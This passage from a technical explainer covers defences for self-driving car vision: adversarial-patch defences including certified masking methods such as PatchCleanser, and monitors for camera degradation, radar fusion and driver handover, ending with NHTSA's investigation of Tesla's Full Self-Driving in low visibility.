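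The first two patch defences, Digital Watermark and Local Gradient Smoothing, relied on rules of thumb about how patches look, according to *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021). Another team then showed that neither worked against an attacker who knew the defence's algorithm and the model's parameters. *PatchZero* (2022) reports that very few later defences considered adaptive attacks.

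### Training on patched images

The most direct defence is to include patches in the model's training. In adversarial training, an engineer alternates between computing patches that fool the current model and adjusting the model's parameters θ to give the right answer despite them. The goal is

$$\min_{\theta} \ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{p} \ L(f_\theta(x \oplus p), y)\right]$$

where *x* ⊕ *p* is the image with the patch in it. This is the worst-case goal from the previous section, with patches as the allowed changes. The engineer can only approximate the inner maximum, because a search for the most harmful patch may miss it. A low error on the patches in the training set therefore doesn't guarantee a low error on the next one.

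Engineers can also use patched images to train a separate model that finds patches. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, retrained three such models on 60% of a new collection of 94,000 images with 94 types of patch. They held back two types, AdvCloak and AdvTshirt, to test the models on unfamiliar patches. The table gives the average precision, out of 100, with which a detector then found people in patched images.

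| Patch | Used in retraining | SAC, before and after | Adversarial YOLO, before and after | NAPGuard, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-SEA | Yes | 51.8 → 71.6 | 66.6 → 72.5 | 83.6 → 86.3 |
| AdvCloak | No | 4.2 → 71.3 | 18.3 → 22.4 | 52.2 → 73.2 |
| AdvTshirt | No | 34.3 → 64.5 | 8.2 → 37.5 | 50.2 → 70.9 |

Retraining raised the scores by an average of 15 points across seven types of patch. Most of the gains carried over to unfamiliar patches, but Adversarial YOLO still did badly on AdvCloak. The researchers had computed all the patches to fool ordinary detectors, not the retrained defences, so these gains don't show how the defences would perform against an attacker who adapts to them.

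### Finding the patch and removing it

Once software has located a patch, it can blank out those pixels before the detector runs, as PatchZero does. PAD, by Jing, Wang and colleagues (2024), needs no training on patches. Because the attacker made the patch separately from the scene, PAD looks for an area whose content is unrelated to its surroundings and whose image quality differs from the rest of the picture.

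Zheng and colleagues tested nine defences of this general kind with 11 detectors. With no defence, the patches reduced the average precision for detecting people to 30.7. The best defence, NutNet, raised it to 76.5, and PAD raised it to 76.1. But PAD took about 30 seconds per image, which is too slow for a moving car. NutNet took about 71 milliseconds, roughly the time a vehicle camera needs to take two images.

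NAPGuard located patches most accurately, but NutNet did more to restore the detector's performance. In photographs of printed patches, PAD performed worse than several other defences because it tended to mistake people for patches and remove them from the image. On a road, the equivalent error would be removing a stop sign because it looks out of place among the trees.

The researchers then designed an adaptive attack for each defence. SAC, the fastest of the nine, was easy to bypass. Local Gradient Smoothing detects abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, so the researchers computed smoother patches. PAD held up well, which they attribute to its large segmentation model, which divides a picture into objects and is hard to compute gradients through. Defences that target properties a patch needs to work were also relatively robust, because an attacker who suppresses such a property also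 weakens the patch.

Tests can be misleading when the attacker does not adapt to the defence. Researchers had broken Local Gradient Smoothing years before the 2025 comparison, yet it still raised average precision there from 30.7 to 71.6 against patches not designed to evade it. PAD's resistance is better evidence of robustness, but it may depend on how hard it is for the attacker to find an effective patch, in which case a better search method could defeat it.

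### Masking once, then twice

A certified defence avoids this problem for the attacks it covers, because its proof applies to every possible patch up to a stated size. PatchCleanser, the best-known example, works with any image classifier. It covers part of the picture with a blank square, called a mask, and runs the classifier on what remains. The patch could be anywhere, so PatchCleanser repeats this with masks in different places, arranged so that at least one hides the whole patch.

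Let *n* be the width of the picture in pixels, *p* the largest width of the patch and *k* the number of mask positions along each axis. Xiang and colleagues calculate the distance *s* between neighbouring positions (the stride) and the width *m* of the masks as

$$s = \left\lceil \frac{n - p + 1}{k} \right\rceil, \qquad m = p + s - 1$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. For a patch 32 pixels wide, a picture 224 pixels wide and six positions, the stride is 193/6, rounded up to 33, and the mask is 32 + 33 − 1 = 64 pixels wide. The masks start at pixels 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160, with the last one moved back to end at the picture's edge.

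Wherever the patch is, at least one mask covers it completely. With pixels numbered from 0, the first mask covers pixels 0 to 63 along one axis, and the second covers pixels 33 to 96. A 32-pixel-wide patch that starts at pixel 32 ends at pixel 63, so it fits under the first mask. A patch that starts one pixel later fits under the second. The same holds along the other axis, so 6 × 6 = 36 masks are enough for the whole picture. They form 630 different pairs.

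The defence then chooses a label as follows:

1. Run the classifier on the picture under each of the 36 masks. If all the labels agree, return that label.
2. If they disagree, take each mask that gave a label other than the most common one. Keep it in place and add each of the 36 masks in turn as a second mask. If all 36 results match the label from the first mask alone, return that label.
3. If no label passes this test, return the most common label from step 1.

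Suppose a classifier labels a patched stop sign "speed limit" under 34 masks, "stop" under one and "yield" under another. A simple vote would return "speed limit". PatchCleanser instead tests the two exceptions by adding a second mask to each. If the "stop" mask already hides the patch, a second mask should not change the label. If the "yield" mask leaves the patch visible, one of the second masks will hide it and probably change the label.

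### Why the answer is certain

The defence is guaranteed to work on pictures that pass a check in advance. The researchers take a clean picture whose correct label they know and run the classifier on it under each of the 36 single masks and each of the 630 pairs of masks. They certify the picture only if all 666 labels are correct.

Now suppose an attacker adds a patch of up to the assumed size to a certified picture. Some mask, *M*, hides the patch completely. Under *M*, the patched picture is identical to the clean one, because the patch was the only difference between them. It follows that none of the three steps can return a wrong label:

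- Step 1 returns a label only if all 36 masks agree. The label under *M* is correct, so they cannot all agree on a wrong one.
- Step 2 returns a wrong label only if it survives every second mask, including *M*. Adding *M* hides the patch and leaves the clean picture under two masks, which the classifier labels correctly, so the wrong label fails the test.
- Step 3 returns a wrong label only if that label was the most common. In that case *M*, which gave the correct label, was one of the exceptions tested in step 2. With the patch hidden, all 36 second masks also gave the correct label, so step 2 had already returned it.

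The argument doesn't depend on what the patch looks like or how much the attacker knows. The share of test pictures that pass the check, called certified accuracy, is therefore a lower limit on accuracy under any attack that the threat model allows. Some of the pictures that fail the check may be safe in practice, but the proof doesn't cover them.

### How many pictures pass

On ImageNet, with a patch covering 2% of the picture, PatchCleanser's best version had a clean accuracy of 83.9% and a certified accuracy of 62.1%. Without the defence, the same classifier had a clean accuracy of 84.8%. The best earlier certified defence had a clean accuracy of 54.6% and a certified accuracy of 26.0%. It worked only with networks that look at small regions separately, which limits how much a patch can affect but also makes the network less accurate.

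The best version used a vision transformer, while a version with a convolutional ResNet certified 53.0%. Gu and colleagues found the reverse for undefended networks, where small patches harmed the transformer more. PatchCleanser's guarantee depends on how well the network recognises a partly covered picture, not on how it reacts to a patch.

The defence's main drawback is computing time. With 36 masks, it took 0.67 seconds per picture on one graphics processor. At 25 miles per hour, a car travels about 7.5 metres in that time, compared with the 11 metres it needed to stop in the earlier example. A faster version with fewer, larger masks took 0.08 seconds, but its certified accuracy was only 44.3%. Xiang and colleagues suggest running the masked copies in parallel on several processors, or applying the defence to only some of a video's frames.

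Later researchers have tried to reduce this computation. *PatchCURE* (2023) can apply the masks to the features that a network's early layers compute, instead of to the picture, so the whole network doesn't have to run again for every mask. In tests reported in *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026), PatchCURE had a clean accuracy of 81.4% on ImageNet and a certified accuracy of 53.4% for a 32-pixel patch.

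Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *CertMask*, claim a certified accuracy of 75.5% for a 2% patch on ImageNet, compared with 64.9% for the best earlier transformer result they cite. Their method uses a single round of overlapping masks, arranged so that several masks (six in the main tests) each hide the patch, wherever it is. If the labels for the masked images disagree, the method returns a label that appears exactly six times, or the most common label if none does.

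It isn't clear that this figure is a guarantee, because the theorems concern how many masks cover the patch, not whether the voting rule withstands an attacker. Suppose the six copies in which a mask hides the patch are labelled "stop", and the attacker designs the patch so that one more copy is also labelled "stop" and the rest "speed limit". "Stop" appears seven times, no label appears exactly six times, and the rule returns "speed limit". Such a patch may be hard to find, but a certificate has to rule it out. A single round also doesn't necessarily take less computation. By the paper's formula, covering a 32-pixel patch six times with 48-pixel masks takes 42 × 28 = 1,176 masked copies, more than the 666 in PatchCleanser's full check.

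### Certifying traffic signs

Traffic signs proved harder to certify than ordinary photographs. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) applied PatchCleanser to a ResNet-50 trained on German signs. The network was 99.2% accurate on clean signs, but the defence certified only 4.8% of them against a patch covering 2.4% of the picture.

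The reason is that many signs differ only in a small symbol at the centre. In a smaller network, masking the border caused about 3% errors, while masking the centre caused 50% to 59%. With the digits hidden, a limit of 30 looks the same as 50 or 80. One wrong label out of 666 is enough to lose the certificate, and none of the 651 speed limit signs in the test passed.

Saxena and colleagues then trained the networks on signs covered by pairs of the defence's own masks, with extra weight on the centre. The defence and its proof did not change, but ResNet-50's certified accuracy rose to 60.0%. With the defence running, its accuracy on clean signs was 93.7%, compared with 96.1% after ordinary training. A stop sign should be easier to certify than a speed limit sign because its red colour and eight-sided outline also identify it, but the published results don't give separate figures for each type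 of sign.

They also tested the defence against computed patches, added digitally. The network labelled 85.7% of the patched signs correctly with the defence and 80.7% without it. With ordinary training, PatchCleanser had lowered accuracy from 76.6% to 74.6%. The researchers computed these patches against the undefended networks, so an adaptive attacker could probably push accuracy below 85.7%. However, no attacker within the threat model could push it below 60.0% on these test signs.

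The table compares the certified results. MRCert, the method of Zhou and colleagues, has a further purpose described below.

| Defence | Test pictures | Largest patch | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCleanser, Xiang and colleagues | ImageNet | 2% of picture | 83.9% | 62.1% | 0.67 seconds per picture to label |
| PatchCURE, tested by Zhou and colleagues | ImageNet | 2% | 81.4% | 53.4% | Designed to be faster than PatchCleanser |
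| CertMask, claimed by Lyu and colleagues | ImageNet | 2% | 84.5% | 75.5% | About 1,176 masked copies, by the paper's formula |
| MRCert, Zhou and colleagues | ImageNet | 2% | 81.3% | 39.5% | About 2.4 seconds per picture to certify |
| PatchCleanser with mask training, Saxena and colleagues | German signs | 2.4% | 93.7% | 60.0% | 666 masked copies to certify |

### Certifying a detector

All these results assume that something has already found the sign and cropped the picture around it. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends certification to pictures with several labels, but a car must also locate each object.

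PatchCleanser's rule relies on every masked copy of a clean picture producing the same answer, so it can't be applied directly to a detector. In a street scene, a mask may completely cover a distant stop sign, and the detector is then correct to report no sign in that copy. The detector may also draw boxes of slightly different sizes around the same object in different copies, so the defence needs a rule for deciding which boxes belong together.

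One solution is to report an object if the detector finds it in any of the masked copies. This helps against hiding attacks, because the attacker would have to hide the sign in every copy, including those in which a mask covers the patch. But it makes appearing attacks easier, since a false sign in a single copy would be enough. Requiring the detector to find the sign in every copy would make appearing attacks harder but hiding attacks easier.

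The best-known certified detectors deal only with hiding attacks. *DetectorGuard* (2021) describes the first of them, which runs a robust classifier alongside the detector and raises an alert if the classifier finds evidence of an object where the detector has drawn no box. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) removed the need to know the patch's size or shape in advance. It divides the image along many vertical and horizontal lines, masks one side of each line at a time, and combines the detections from the unmasked sides. This works well if the patch is some distance from the object, but if the patch is on the stop sign itself, any mask that covers the whole patch also covers part of the sign.

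Zheng and colleagues tested DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker with the T-SEA patch on pictures of people. With the detector YOLOv3, average precision was 32.2 with no defence, 68.5 with DetectorGuard and 69.2 with ObjectSeeker. NutNet, which offers no guarantee, reached 87.4. An engineer has to choose between better results on known patches and a guarantee for some objects that also covers unknown patches. The guarantee depends on assumptions about the number of patches, and the computation ObjectSeeker needs rises steeply with that number.

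### When a warning is enough

It is easier to prove that a system will notice a patch than that it will recover the correct label. Minority Reports, an earlier masking defence, raises an alert when the masked copies disagree in a suspicious way. Xiang and colleagues compared it with PatchCleanser using the same masks. They found that Minority Reports could certify that it would notice a patch in up to 74.3% of ImageNet pictures, though its clean accuracy was lower than PatchCleanser's. The two methods did about equally well when their clean accuracy was the same.

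An attacker can trigger an alert on purpose. A driver can look at the sign and decide what to do, but a driverless car has to respond on its own. If it stopped at every alert, anyone with a sticker could block a road.

*Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) tested several certified warning systems on German traffic signs and on ordinary pictures from ImageNet. In both cases, the share of pictures with a certificate was lower than the measured success rate, and the gap was larger for signs. This suggests that certificates are an especially cautious estimate for signs, at least against the attacks in that test.

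### What the certificate does not cover

Certified accuracy is measured on a set of clean test pictures, but the pictures a car takes on the road may already contain a patch. Zhou and colleagues prove that PatchCleanser's check can never certify a picture in which a patch has changed the classifier's label. Masking the patch restores the correct label, which differs from the label of the unmasked picture, so the check fails. PatchCleanser may still return the correct label, but there is no proof at the time that it is correct.

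MRCert is designed to provide that proof by applying up to four masks at once. It certified 35.1% of the ImageNet pictures in which a computed patch 16 pixels wide had fooled the classifier, while PatchCURE certified none. With a 32-pixel patch, MRCert certified 24.8%. This is an advance in what a system can prove while running, but it leaves most of these pictures without a certificate.

A second patch makes certification much harder. In a test on 500 ImageNet pictures, PatchCleanser certified 63.2% against one patch covering 2% of the picture, but 45.8% against two patches covering 1% each. Two patches require a pair of masks where one patch requires a single mask, so the check uses combinations of up to four masks instead of up to two. With 36 mask positions, this raises the number of combinations from 666 to 66,711. The guarantee for one patch does not cover Eykholt and colleagues' two-rectangle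 stickers on a stop sign, unless the assumed patch is large enough to contain both rectangles.

The guarantee also depends on the patch's assumed shape and maximum size. If a manufacturer sets the size limit too high, the masks hide more of the sign and fewer pictures pass. If the limit is too low, an attacker can use a larger patch, to which the proof doesn't apply. When Xiang and colleagues allowed any rectangle covering up to 1% of the picture, instead of only a square, certified accuracy fell from 68.2% to 49.8%.

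The patches in these tests are small for a road sign. In a picture cropped tightly to a 30-inch stop sign, the patch that Saxena and colleagues assumed would be less than 5 inches wide. Hingun and colleagues' smallest patch was 10 inches wide, and the successful attacks on real stop signs used larger ones. On ImageNet, a patch covering a quarter of the picture reduced PatchCleanser's certified accuracy to 20.5%. If a patch covers most of a sign, any mask that hides the patch also hides most of the sign, and masking cannot recover the hidden information.

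The proof also depends on everything outside the patch staying the same. This is true in a digital test, which changes only the pixels in the patch. With a real sticker, lens blur and the camera's colour processing can spread its edge by a few pixels, so the manufacturer has to allow a margin. A large bright sticker might also change the automatic exposure of the whole image, which masking can't undo.

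### Maps and sign inspection

A map that records where stop signs stand gives the car information that a sticker cannot change. If the map shows a stop sign at the next junction, the car can prepare to stop even if its camera system misses the sign or mistakes it for a speed limit sign. Radar and lidar can help check what objects are there, but they generally cannot confirm what is written on a sign.

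The map helps most against hiding attacks if the car stops whenever either the map or the camera indicates a stop sign, but a false sign would still make the car brake. If the car required both to agree, a false sign would have no effect, but hiding a real one would work again. A reasonable compromise is to always stop at signs on the map, and to slow down and look longer at signs that aren't on it. The car cannot ignore unmapped signs, because the map may not yet include new or temporary ones.

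An attacker can also look for gaps in the map. Suppose the map lacks 2% of stop signs and a patch hides a sign on 30% of approaches. If the two failures were independent, the car would miss a patched sign 0.6% of the time. But an attacker who knows which signs the map lacks can patch one of those, where the car relies on its camera alone and will miss the sign 30% of the time. The map still reduces the number of places where an attack can work, and frequent updates reduce it further.

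Road authorities can remove the patch. This works against any pattern and protects every model of car, and an inspector can notice stickers on a stop sign without knowing how a vision system works. Designs that blend in with the sign, like those in *The Outline of Deception*, would be harder to spot. Inspection is also slow, and a sticker can do harm until a worker removes it.

Cars could shorten that time by reporting places where the map shows a sign but the camera does not find one. A single report might mean only that a lorry blocked the view. If many cars miss the same sign in clear weather, the authority has good reason to send someone to look, whether the cause is a sticker, an overgrown branch or a missing sign.

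## Defences against sensor error, and what happened when one failed

Sensor error doesn't adapt to defences, but it takes many forms, so carmakers use several defences in sequence: cameras that record more of the scene, models trained on damaged images, software that compares successive images, a check on whether the view is still good enough, sensors of other types, and finally a driver who takes over or a car that slows down. The US investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving concerns the check on the view, which has to work when the earlier defences are not enough.

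### Capturing more of the scene

High dynamic range (HDR) capture deals with saturation by combining exposures of different lengths. In the earlier example, an exposure short enough for a bright sky left a shaded stop sign with 20 photoelectrons per pixel and a signal-to-noise ratio of 3. An exposure 50 times longer would give the sign 1,000 photoelectrons and a ratio of about 31. It would also saturate the sky, but the processor can take the sky from the short exposure and the sign from the long one.

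Anything that moves between the two exposures appears in a different place in each, and the processor may leave a ghost or a torn edge when it combines them. Some vehicle sensors avoid this by putting a large and a small photodiode in each pixel and exposing both at once. The small one collects light more slowly, so it can be exposed for longer in daylight without saturating. This also helps with flickering LED signs, because the exposure can last a whole flicker cycle, but moving objects still blur.

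HDR cannot remove flare, because the stray light arrives at the pixel together with the light from the sign. If flare adds 4,000 photoelectrons to the sign's 1,000, software can subtract the average amount, but the random variation in the extra light remains, so the signal-to-noise ratio falls from 31 to 1,000/√5,025, or about 14. A lens hood, a better coating or a clean windscreen keeps some of the stray light from reaching the sensor.

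An engineer can also bypass parts of the image signal processor and give the model the sensor's raw readings. A 12-bit reading distinguishes 4,096 levels of brightness, compared with 256 in an 8-bit image, so it preserves faint differences that conversion to 8 bits would discard. Tesla may be doing something like this. According to NHTSA, Tesla claimed on an earnings call in April 2025 that a new "direct photon-counting" capability eliminates degradation from glare. The agency did not know which cars had it, and in July 2026 it asked Tesla for a technical description. Raw readings could help where glare has only lowered the contrast, but not where it has saturated the pixels.

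### Training on degraded pictures

AugMix, one of the best-known training methods for this purpose, runs each training picture through several short chains of simple operations, such as rotating it or reducing its number of colours. It then blends the results with the original:

$$x_{\text{mix}} = m\,x + (1-m)\sum_{i} w_i A_i(x)$$

Here *x* is the original picture and *A*ᵢ(*x*) is the picture after chain *i*. The weights *w*ᵢ are random and add up to 1, and *m* is a random number between 0 and 1. Training also penalises the model for assigning different label probabilities to the original and to two such blends of it. This pushes the model to give the same answer when the picture changes modestly.

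Training on artificially altered images helps more with a real camera when the alterations closely resemble the changes the camera produces. Baek and colleagues found that adding AugMix and DeepAugment helped on ImageNet-C but not on photographs taken with varied camera settings, where training on similar photographs worked better.

Simulating the physics is a compromise between simple image operations and a costly collection of real pictures. Aher (2026), in *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis*, used it to train a monitor, and the same pictures could train a detector. The formula for fog is

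$$I'(x) = I(x)\,t(x) + A\,(1 - t(x)), \qquad t(x) = e^{-\beta D(x)}$$

*I*(*x*) is the brightness of the clear picture at point *x*, *A* is the brightness of the fog, *D*(*x*) is the distance to the object at that point, and β is the density of the fog. With β = 0.03 per metre, a sign 10 metres away keeps 74% of its contrast and a sign 40 metres away keeps 30%. Real fog also fades distant objects more than near ones, an effect that a uniform grey layer would not reproduce. Ordinary photographs don't record distances, so Aher used relative distances that another network estimated from each picture.

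Kees and colleagues point out that training on faulty images works only up to a certain amount of damage and can lower accuracy on clean images. Training also cannot restore what the camera never recorded. For example, a model cannot read an LED sign that was dark during the whole exposure, however many dark signs it has trained on.

### Filtering over time

A car can recover some of this missing information from other images. Averaging *n* aligned images raises the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of √*n* if their noise is independent, so averaging nine short exposures of the shaded stop sign would raise its ratio from 3 to 9. Software has to align the images first, and any misalignment blurs the result.

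Software can also combine the detector's decisions instead of its images. Take a detector that misses a sign in 10% of images, independently each time, and a rule that reports the sign if it appears in at least three of five images. The rule fails if the detector misses the sign three or more times:

$$P(\text{missed}) = \sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k}\, 0.1^k\, 0.9^{5-k} \approx 0.9\%$$

If the detector also reports a false sign in a given spot in 1% of images, the rule would accept it only about once in 100,000 groups of five. Waiting for five images at 30 images a second causes a delay of a sixth of a second, in which a car at 70 miles per hour travels about 5 metres.

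This works much less well when errors persist across images. If dirt on the lens hides the sign in every image on 1% of approaches, the rule fails on about 1.8% of approaches instead of 0.9%. Using more images would reduce the random misses but would not help with the dirt. Comparing images can reveal the dirt, because a sign moves across the picture as the car approaches, while a speck on the lens stays in the same place.

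### Noticing that the image is bad

If the camera is producing bad images and nothing can repair them, the car needs degradation detection, which is software that assesses whether the view is still good enough to rely on. A detector cannot do this job by itself, partly because, as Kees and colleagues explain, another sensor can check an object that the detector has reported, but an object it has missed goes unnoticed.

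Their system at the German Aerospace Center measures 12 properties of each image, including brightness, contrast, sharpness and the share of overexposed pixels. A small network, trained on American driving pictures, estimates how likely that combination of properties is. The system then adjusts the confidence that a detection needs:

$$\text{threshold} = \tfrac{1}{2}\tanh\big(\alpha\,(L(x) - \tau)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}$$

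*L*(*x*) is the logarithm of the estimated likelihood of image *x*, τ is roughly the median value for the training pictures, and α sets how abruptly the threshold changes. For a typical image, *L* = τ and the threshold is 0.5. For a poor image with α(*L* − τ) = −1, the threshold is 0.12. The system would therefore discard a pedestrian detected with a confidence of 0.3 in the typical image but report one detected with the same confidence in the poor image.

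The lower threshold also lets through more false detections. Kees and colleagues accept this for highly automated cars because hitting a pedestrian is worse than braking when no one is there. In a test on only five pictures, their measure responded to all six kinds of damage tested, including noise, dirt, lens flare and blur. It also gave low values to undamaged pictures from a driving simulator, so it measures how unfamiliar an image is, and image quality only indirectly.

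Aher takes a different approach and trains a network to recognise particular faults. From a single image, the network estimates which of 12 degradations are present and how severe each one is, on a scale from 0 to 1. It also marks the unreliable parts of the image. A health score combines the severities:

$$H = \prod_{i=1}^{12} (1 - s_i)^{a_i}$$

*s*ᵢ is the severity of degradation *i*, and *a*ᵢ is an exponent that Aher chose to reflect how dangerous it is. A score of 0.9 or more counts as healthy and a score below 0.6 as critical. Glare has an exponent of 1.65, so glare of severity 0.3 alone lowers the score to 0.7^1.65, or 0.56, which is critical. JPEG compression of the same severity, with an exponent of 0.76, lowers it only to 0.76. Because the terms are multiplied rather than averaged, one serious fault can bring the score down even when everything else is fine.

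Aher trained the network on street photographs with artificial degradations, usually one or two per picture, and left some clean. To see whether the warnings came early enough, Aher increased the severity of each degradation in steps of 0.1 and ran a separate detector, YOLOv8, on the same pictures. The monitor gave a warning when the health score fell below 0.8. Aher counted the detector as having failed when its average precision had dropped by 20%. The lead in the table is the difference in severity between the warning and the failure, and the correlation is between the health score and the detector's precision.

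| Degradation | Exponent | Lead before detector failure | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 1.30 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Rain | 1.10 | 0.30 | 0.99 |
| Snow | 1.20 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| Low light | 1.30 | 0.30 | 0.99 |
| Motion blur | 1.54 | 0.10 | 0.98 |
| JPEG compression | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Blockage on the lens | 1.84 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Defocus | 1.54 | Detector did not fail | −0.91 |
| Glare or flare | 1.65 | Detector did not fail | 0.89 |
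| Dark corners (vignetting) | 0.77 | Detector did not fail | 0.75 |
| Sensor noise | 1.05 | Detector did not fail | 0.73 |
| Wrong exposure | 0.95 | Detector did not fail | 0.90 |

In all seven cases of failure, the monitor gave a warning before the detector failed, with an average lead of 0.47. The detector's own confidence and three general measures of image quality gave no advance warning. A simpler monitor, which measured how far an image was from clean ones, had a lead of 0.19. On average, the health score was within 0.064 of the value that Aher's formula gave for the known severities. The network took 2.3 milliseconds per image on a powerful desktop graphics card, so speed should not be a serious obstacle.

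The lead is measured in units of severity, though, so how many seconds of warning a driver gets depends on how quickly conditions worsen. If fog thickens steadily from nothing to the maximum over 20 seconds, a lead of 0.5 gives 10 seconds of warning. If a car enters a dust cloud and severity rises by the same amount in one second, the same lead gives half a second.

Some of the lead also comes from how Aher defined the score. By the formula, fog lowers it below 0.8 at a severity of only about 0.16, so an accurate monitor would warn early whatever the detector did. For compression, the monitor seems to have been too cautious. The test ended at a severity of 1.0, so a lead of 0.90 means the monitor warned at 0.1 or below, where the formula gives a healthy score of at least 0.92.

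The experiment is of little help with glare, the case that matters most for the Tesla investigation. The monitor warned of all 12 degradations, including five that never made the detector fail, one of which was glare. Those warnings may have been justified, since a patch of glare can hide one pedestrian without changing a detector's average precision very much, or they may have been false alarms. The published warning rates do not include how often clean pictures set off the monitor.

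Aher also tried the monitor on real pictures of fog, rain and snow, without further training. It identified the weather with a balanced accuracy (the average accuracy across the types) of 84.2%. That is encouraging for a network trained on artificial damage, but fog, rain and snow all reduce visibility, and the test did not include real glare or a dirty lens. Aher acknowledges that nobody has yet checked the score against measured camera health on the road, and that the monitor does not cover dead pixels, rolling-shutter distortion or a wiper crossing the view.

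### Adding another sensor

Radar sends out radio waves and measures their reflections, so it doesn't need daylight and can work through fog that blinds a camera. If the camera misses an obstacle with probability *p*₁ and the radar with probability *p*₂, and some common cause disables both with probability *c*, then

$$P(\text{both miss}) = c + (1 - c)\,p_1 p_2$$

If two sensors have miss rates of 1% and 2% and no common cause of failure, both miss the obstacle 0.02% of the time. If a common cause also disables both sensors 0.1% of the time, that rises sixfold to 0.12%. Halving the camera's miss rate would then lower the total only to 0.11%.

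Such a common cause could be a power failure, a crashed computer, thick mud across the front of the car, or a mistake in the software that combines the two signals. By this calculation, combining sensors helps more when they fail for different reasons. A second camera beside the first adds little protection in fog. Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, also loses range in fog because water droplets scatter the beam.

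A system that combines sensors also needs a rule for what to do when their readings conflict. Suppose that the camera falsely detects an obstacle on 0.5% of empty stretches of road and the radar on 1%, and that all errors are independent. The table shows the results of each braking rule.

| Rule | Obstacles missed | False alarms on empty road |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the camera alone | 1% | 0.5% |
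| Trust the radar alone | 2% | 1% |
| Brake if either reports an obstacle | 0.02% | 1.5% |
| Brake only if both do | 3% | 0.005% |

Accepting an alarm from either sensor makes misses 50 times rarer than with the camera alone but triples the false alarms. Requiring both sensors to agree reduces false alarms but misses more obstacles than either sensor would alone. Real systems mostly avoid both extremes by giving more weight to whichever sensor is more reliable in the current conditions.

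Radar can help reveal a problem with the camera, although it cannot read a stop sign. If radar keeps tracking a vehicle that the camera no longer detects, this is evidence that the camera's view is degraded, even though the software may classify each image as normal on its own.

### Cameras alone or cameras with radar

Tesla began moving to cameras alone in mid-2021, and it switched off the radar in cars that already had it. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, explaining why on Twitter: "Vision became so good that radar actually reduced SNR" (signal-to-noise ratio). He added that humans drive with their eyes, so cameras and neural networks should be able to drive too.

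Musk's first point can be true of a particular system. Radar usually measures distance well and direction poorly. Suppose a camera locates the vehicle ahead to within 0.2 metres sideways and a radar to within 0.6 metres (both standard deviations). A plain average of the two has an error of 0.32 metres, which is worse than the camera alone. If the two error sizes are known, however, the software can weight each estimate by the inverse of its variance. The camera then gets 90% of the weight and the error falls to 0.19 metres, slightly better than the camera alone. An extra sensor therefore makes the estimate worse only if the software gives it the wrong weight.

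The example also shows why fusion depends on detecting degradation. If fog raises the camera's error to 1.2 metres and the software keeps the old weights, the combined error is 1.08 metres. If the software detects the fog and recalculates the weights, the error is 0.54 metres. Musk's remark best describes clear days, when the radar contributes almost nothing, but in fog the same radar can be the better sensor.

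His comparison with human drivers is weaker. It suggests that driving with vision alone is possible, but people also crash in fog and low sun, and careful drivers slow down when visibility is poor. Jalopnik asks why a car should be limited to human senses when it could have better ones, and notes that many ordinary cars already use radar for cruise control. It also claims that low visibility has little effect on radar or lidar, which is fair for radar but overstates how well lidar works in fog.

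Yeniçağ's *Elon Musk'tan otonom sürüş itirafı* reports that each of Waymo's driverless taxis uses 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars. It also reports Musk's admission that Tesla's system has difficulty detecting small, dark animals on grey asphalt at night. Lidar and radar would be less affected because they supply their own illumination. Tesla's choice to use only cameras does have advantages, since each extra sensor costs money, needs calibration and is another source of false alarms, but the argument for it is weakest in poor visibility.

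### Handing over or slowing down

When a car can no longer rely on its view, it can ask the driver to take over. This takes time that the car spends moving at full speed. At 70 miles per hour, or 31.3 metres per second, a driver who needs 2.5 seconds covers

$$31.3 \times 2.5 \approx 78 \text{ metres}$$

before braking. With a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, the car needs another 70 metres to stop, so the warning has to come about 148 metres before the obstacle. If it comes one second before a collision, the driver has not yet touched the brake when the car hits the obstacle.

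Slowing down early makes the handover easier. If fog limits the view to 80 metres, the same driver can stop in time from about 45 miles per hour, but not from 70. A car that brakes automatically after a 0.2-second delay could stop within 80 metres from about 72 miles per hour, but only if its sensors detect the obstacle as soon as it is within that distance. Slowing sharply on a motorway also endangers whoever is behind the car, particularly in fog.

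Aher suggests matching the response to the health score. With a degraded score, the car might leave a longer gap or check the camera against other sensors. With a critical score, it might alert the driver, hand over control or carry out a minimal-risk manoeuvre, such as stopping in a safe place. These steps would need separate thresholds for each type of car, because a score that is acceptable at parking speed may be dangerous on a motorway.

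False alerts are also a problem, because a driver who has learned that most alerts are false may react late to a real one. Suppose the view becomes dangerously bad in one minute in a thousand, and a monitor detects 95% of those minutes but also gives a false alert in 1% of the others. In 1,000 minutes of driving, it would give about one justified alert and ten false ones. A manufacturer can raise the threshold to reduce false alerts, but the monitor will then miss more dangerous minutes.

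Drivers may also pay less attention the better the assistance seems. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) calls this automation complacency and describes a crash in California on 13 October 2026, in which a Tesla struck a parked patrol car and seriously injured two officers. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving engaged. Nobody has confirmed that the system was active at the moment of impact or that poor visibility played any part. If his account is right, the estimate of 2.5 seconds would have been too short for him.

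### The investigation of Tesla's warnings

Tesla had replaced its radar with cameras and a degradation detection system that it sent to new and existing cars as a software update. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Full Self-Driving on 17 October 2024, after four reported crashes in reduced visibility. *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* reports that in one of them, a 2021 Model Y struck and killed a pedestrian. That crash happened on 28 November 2023, and Tesla submitted its report on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the detection system the next day.

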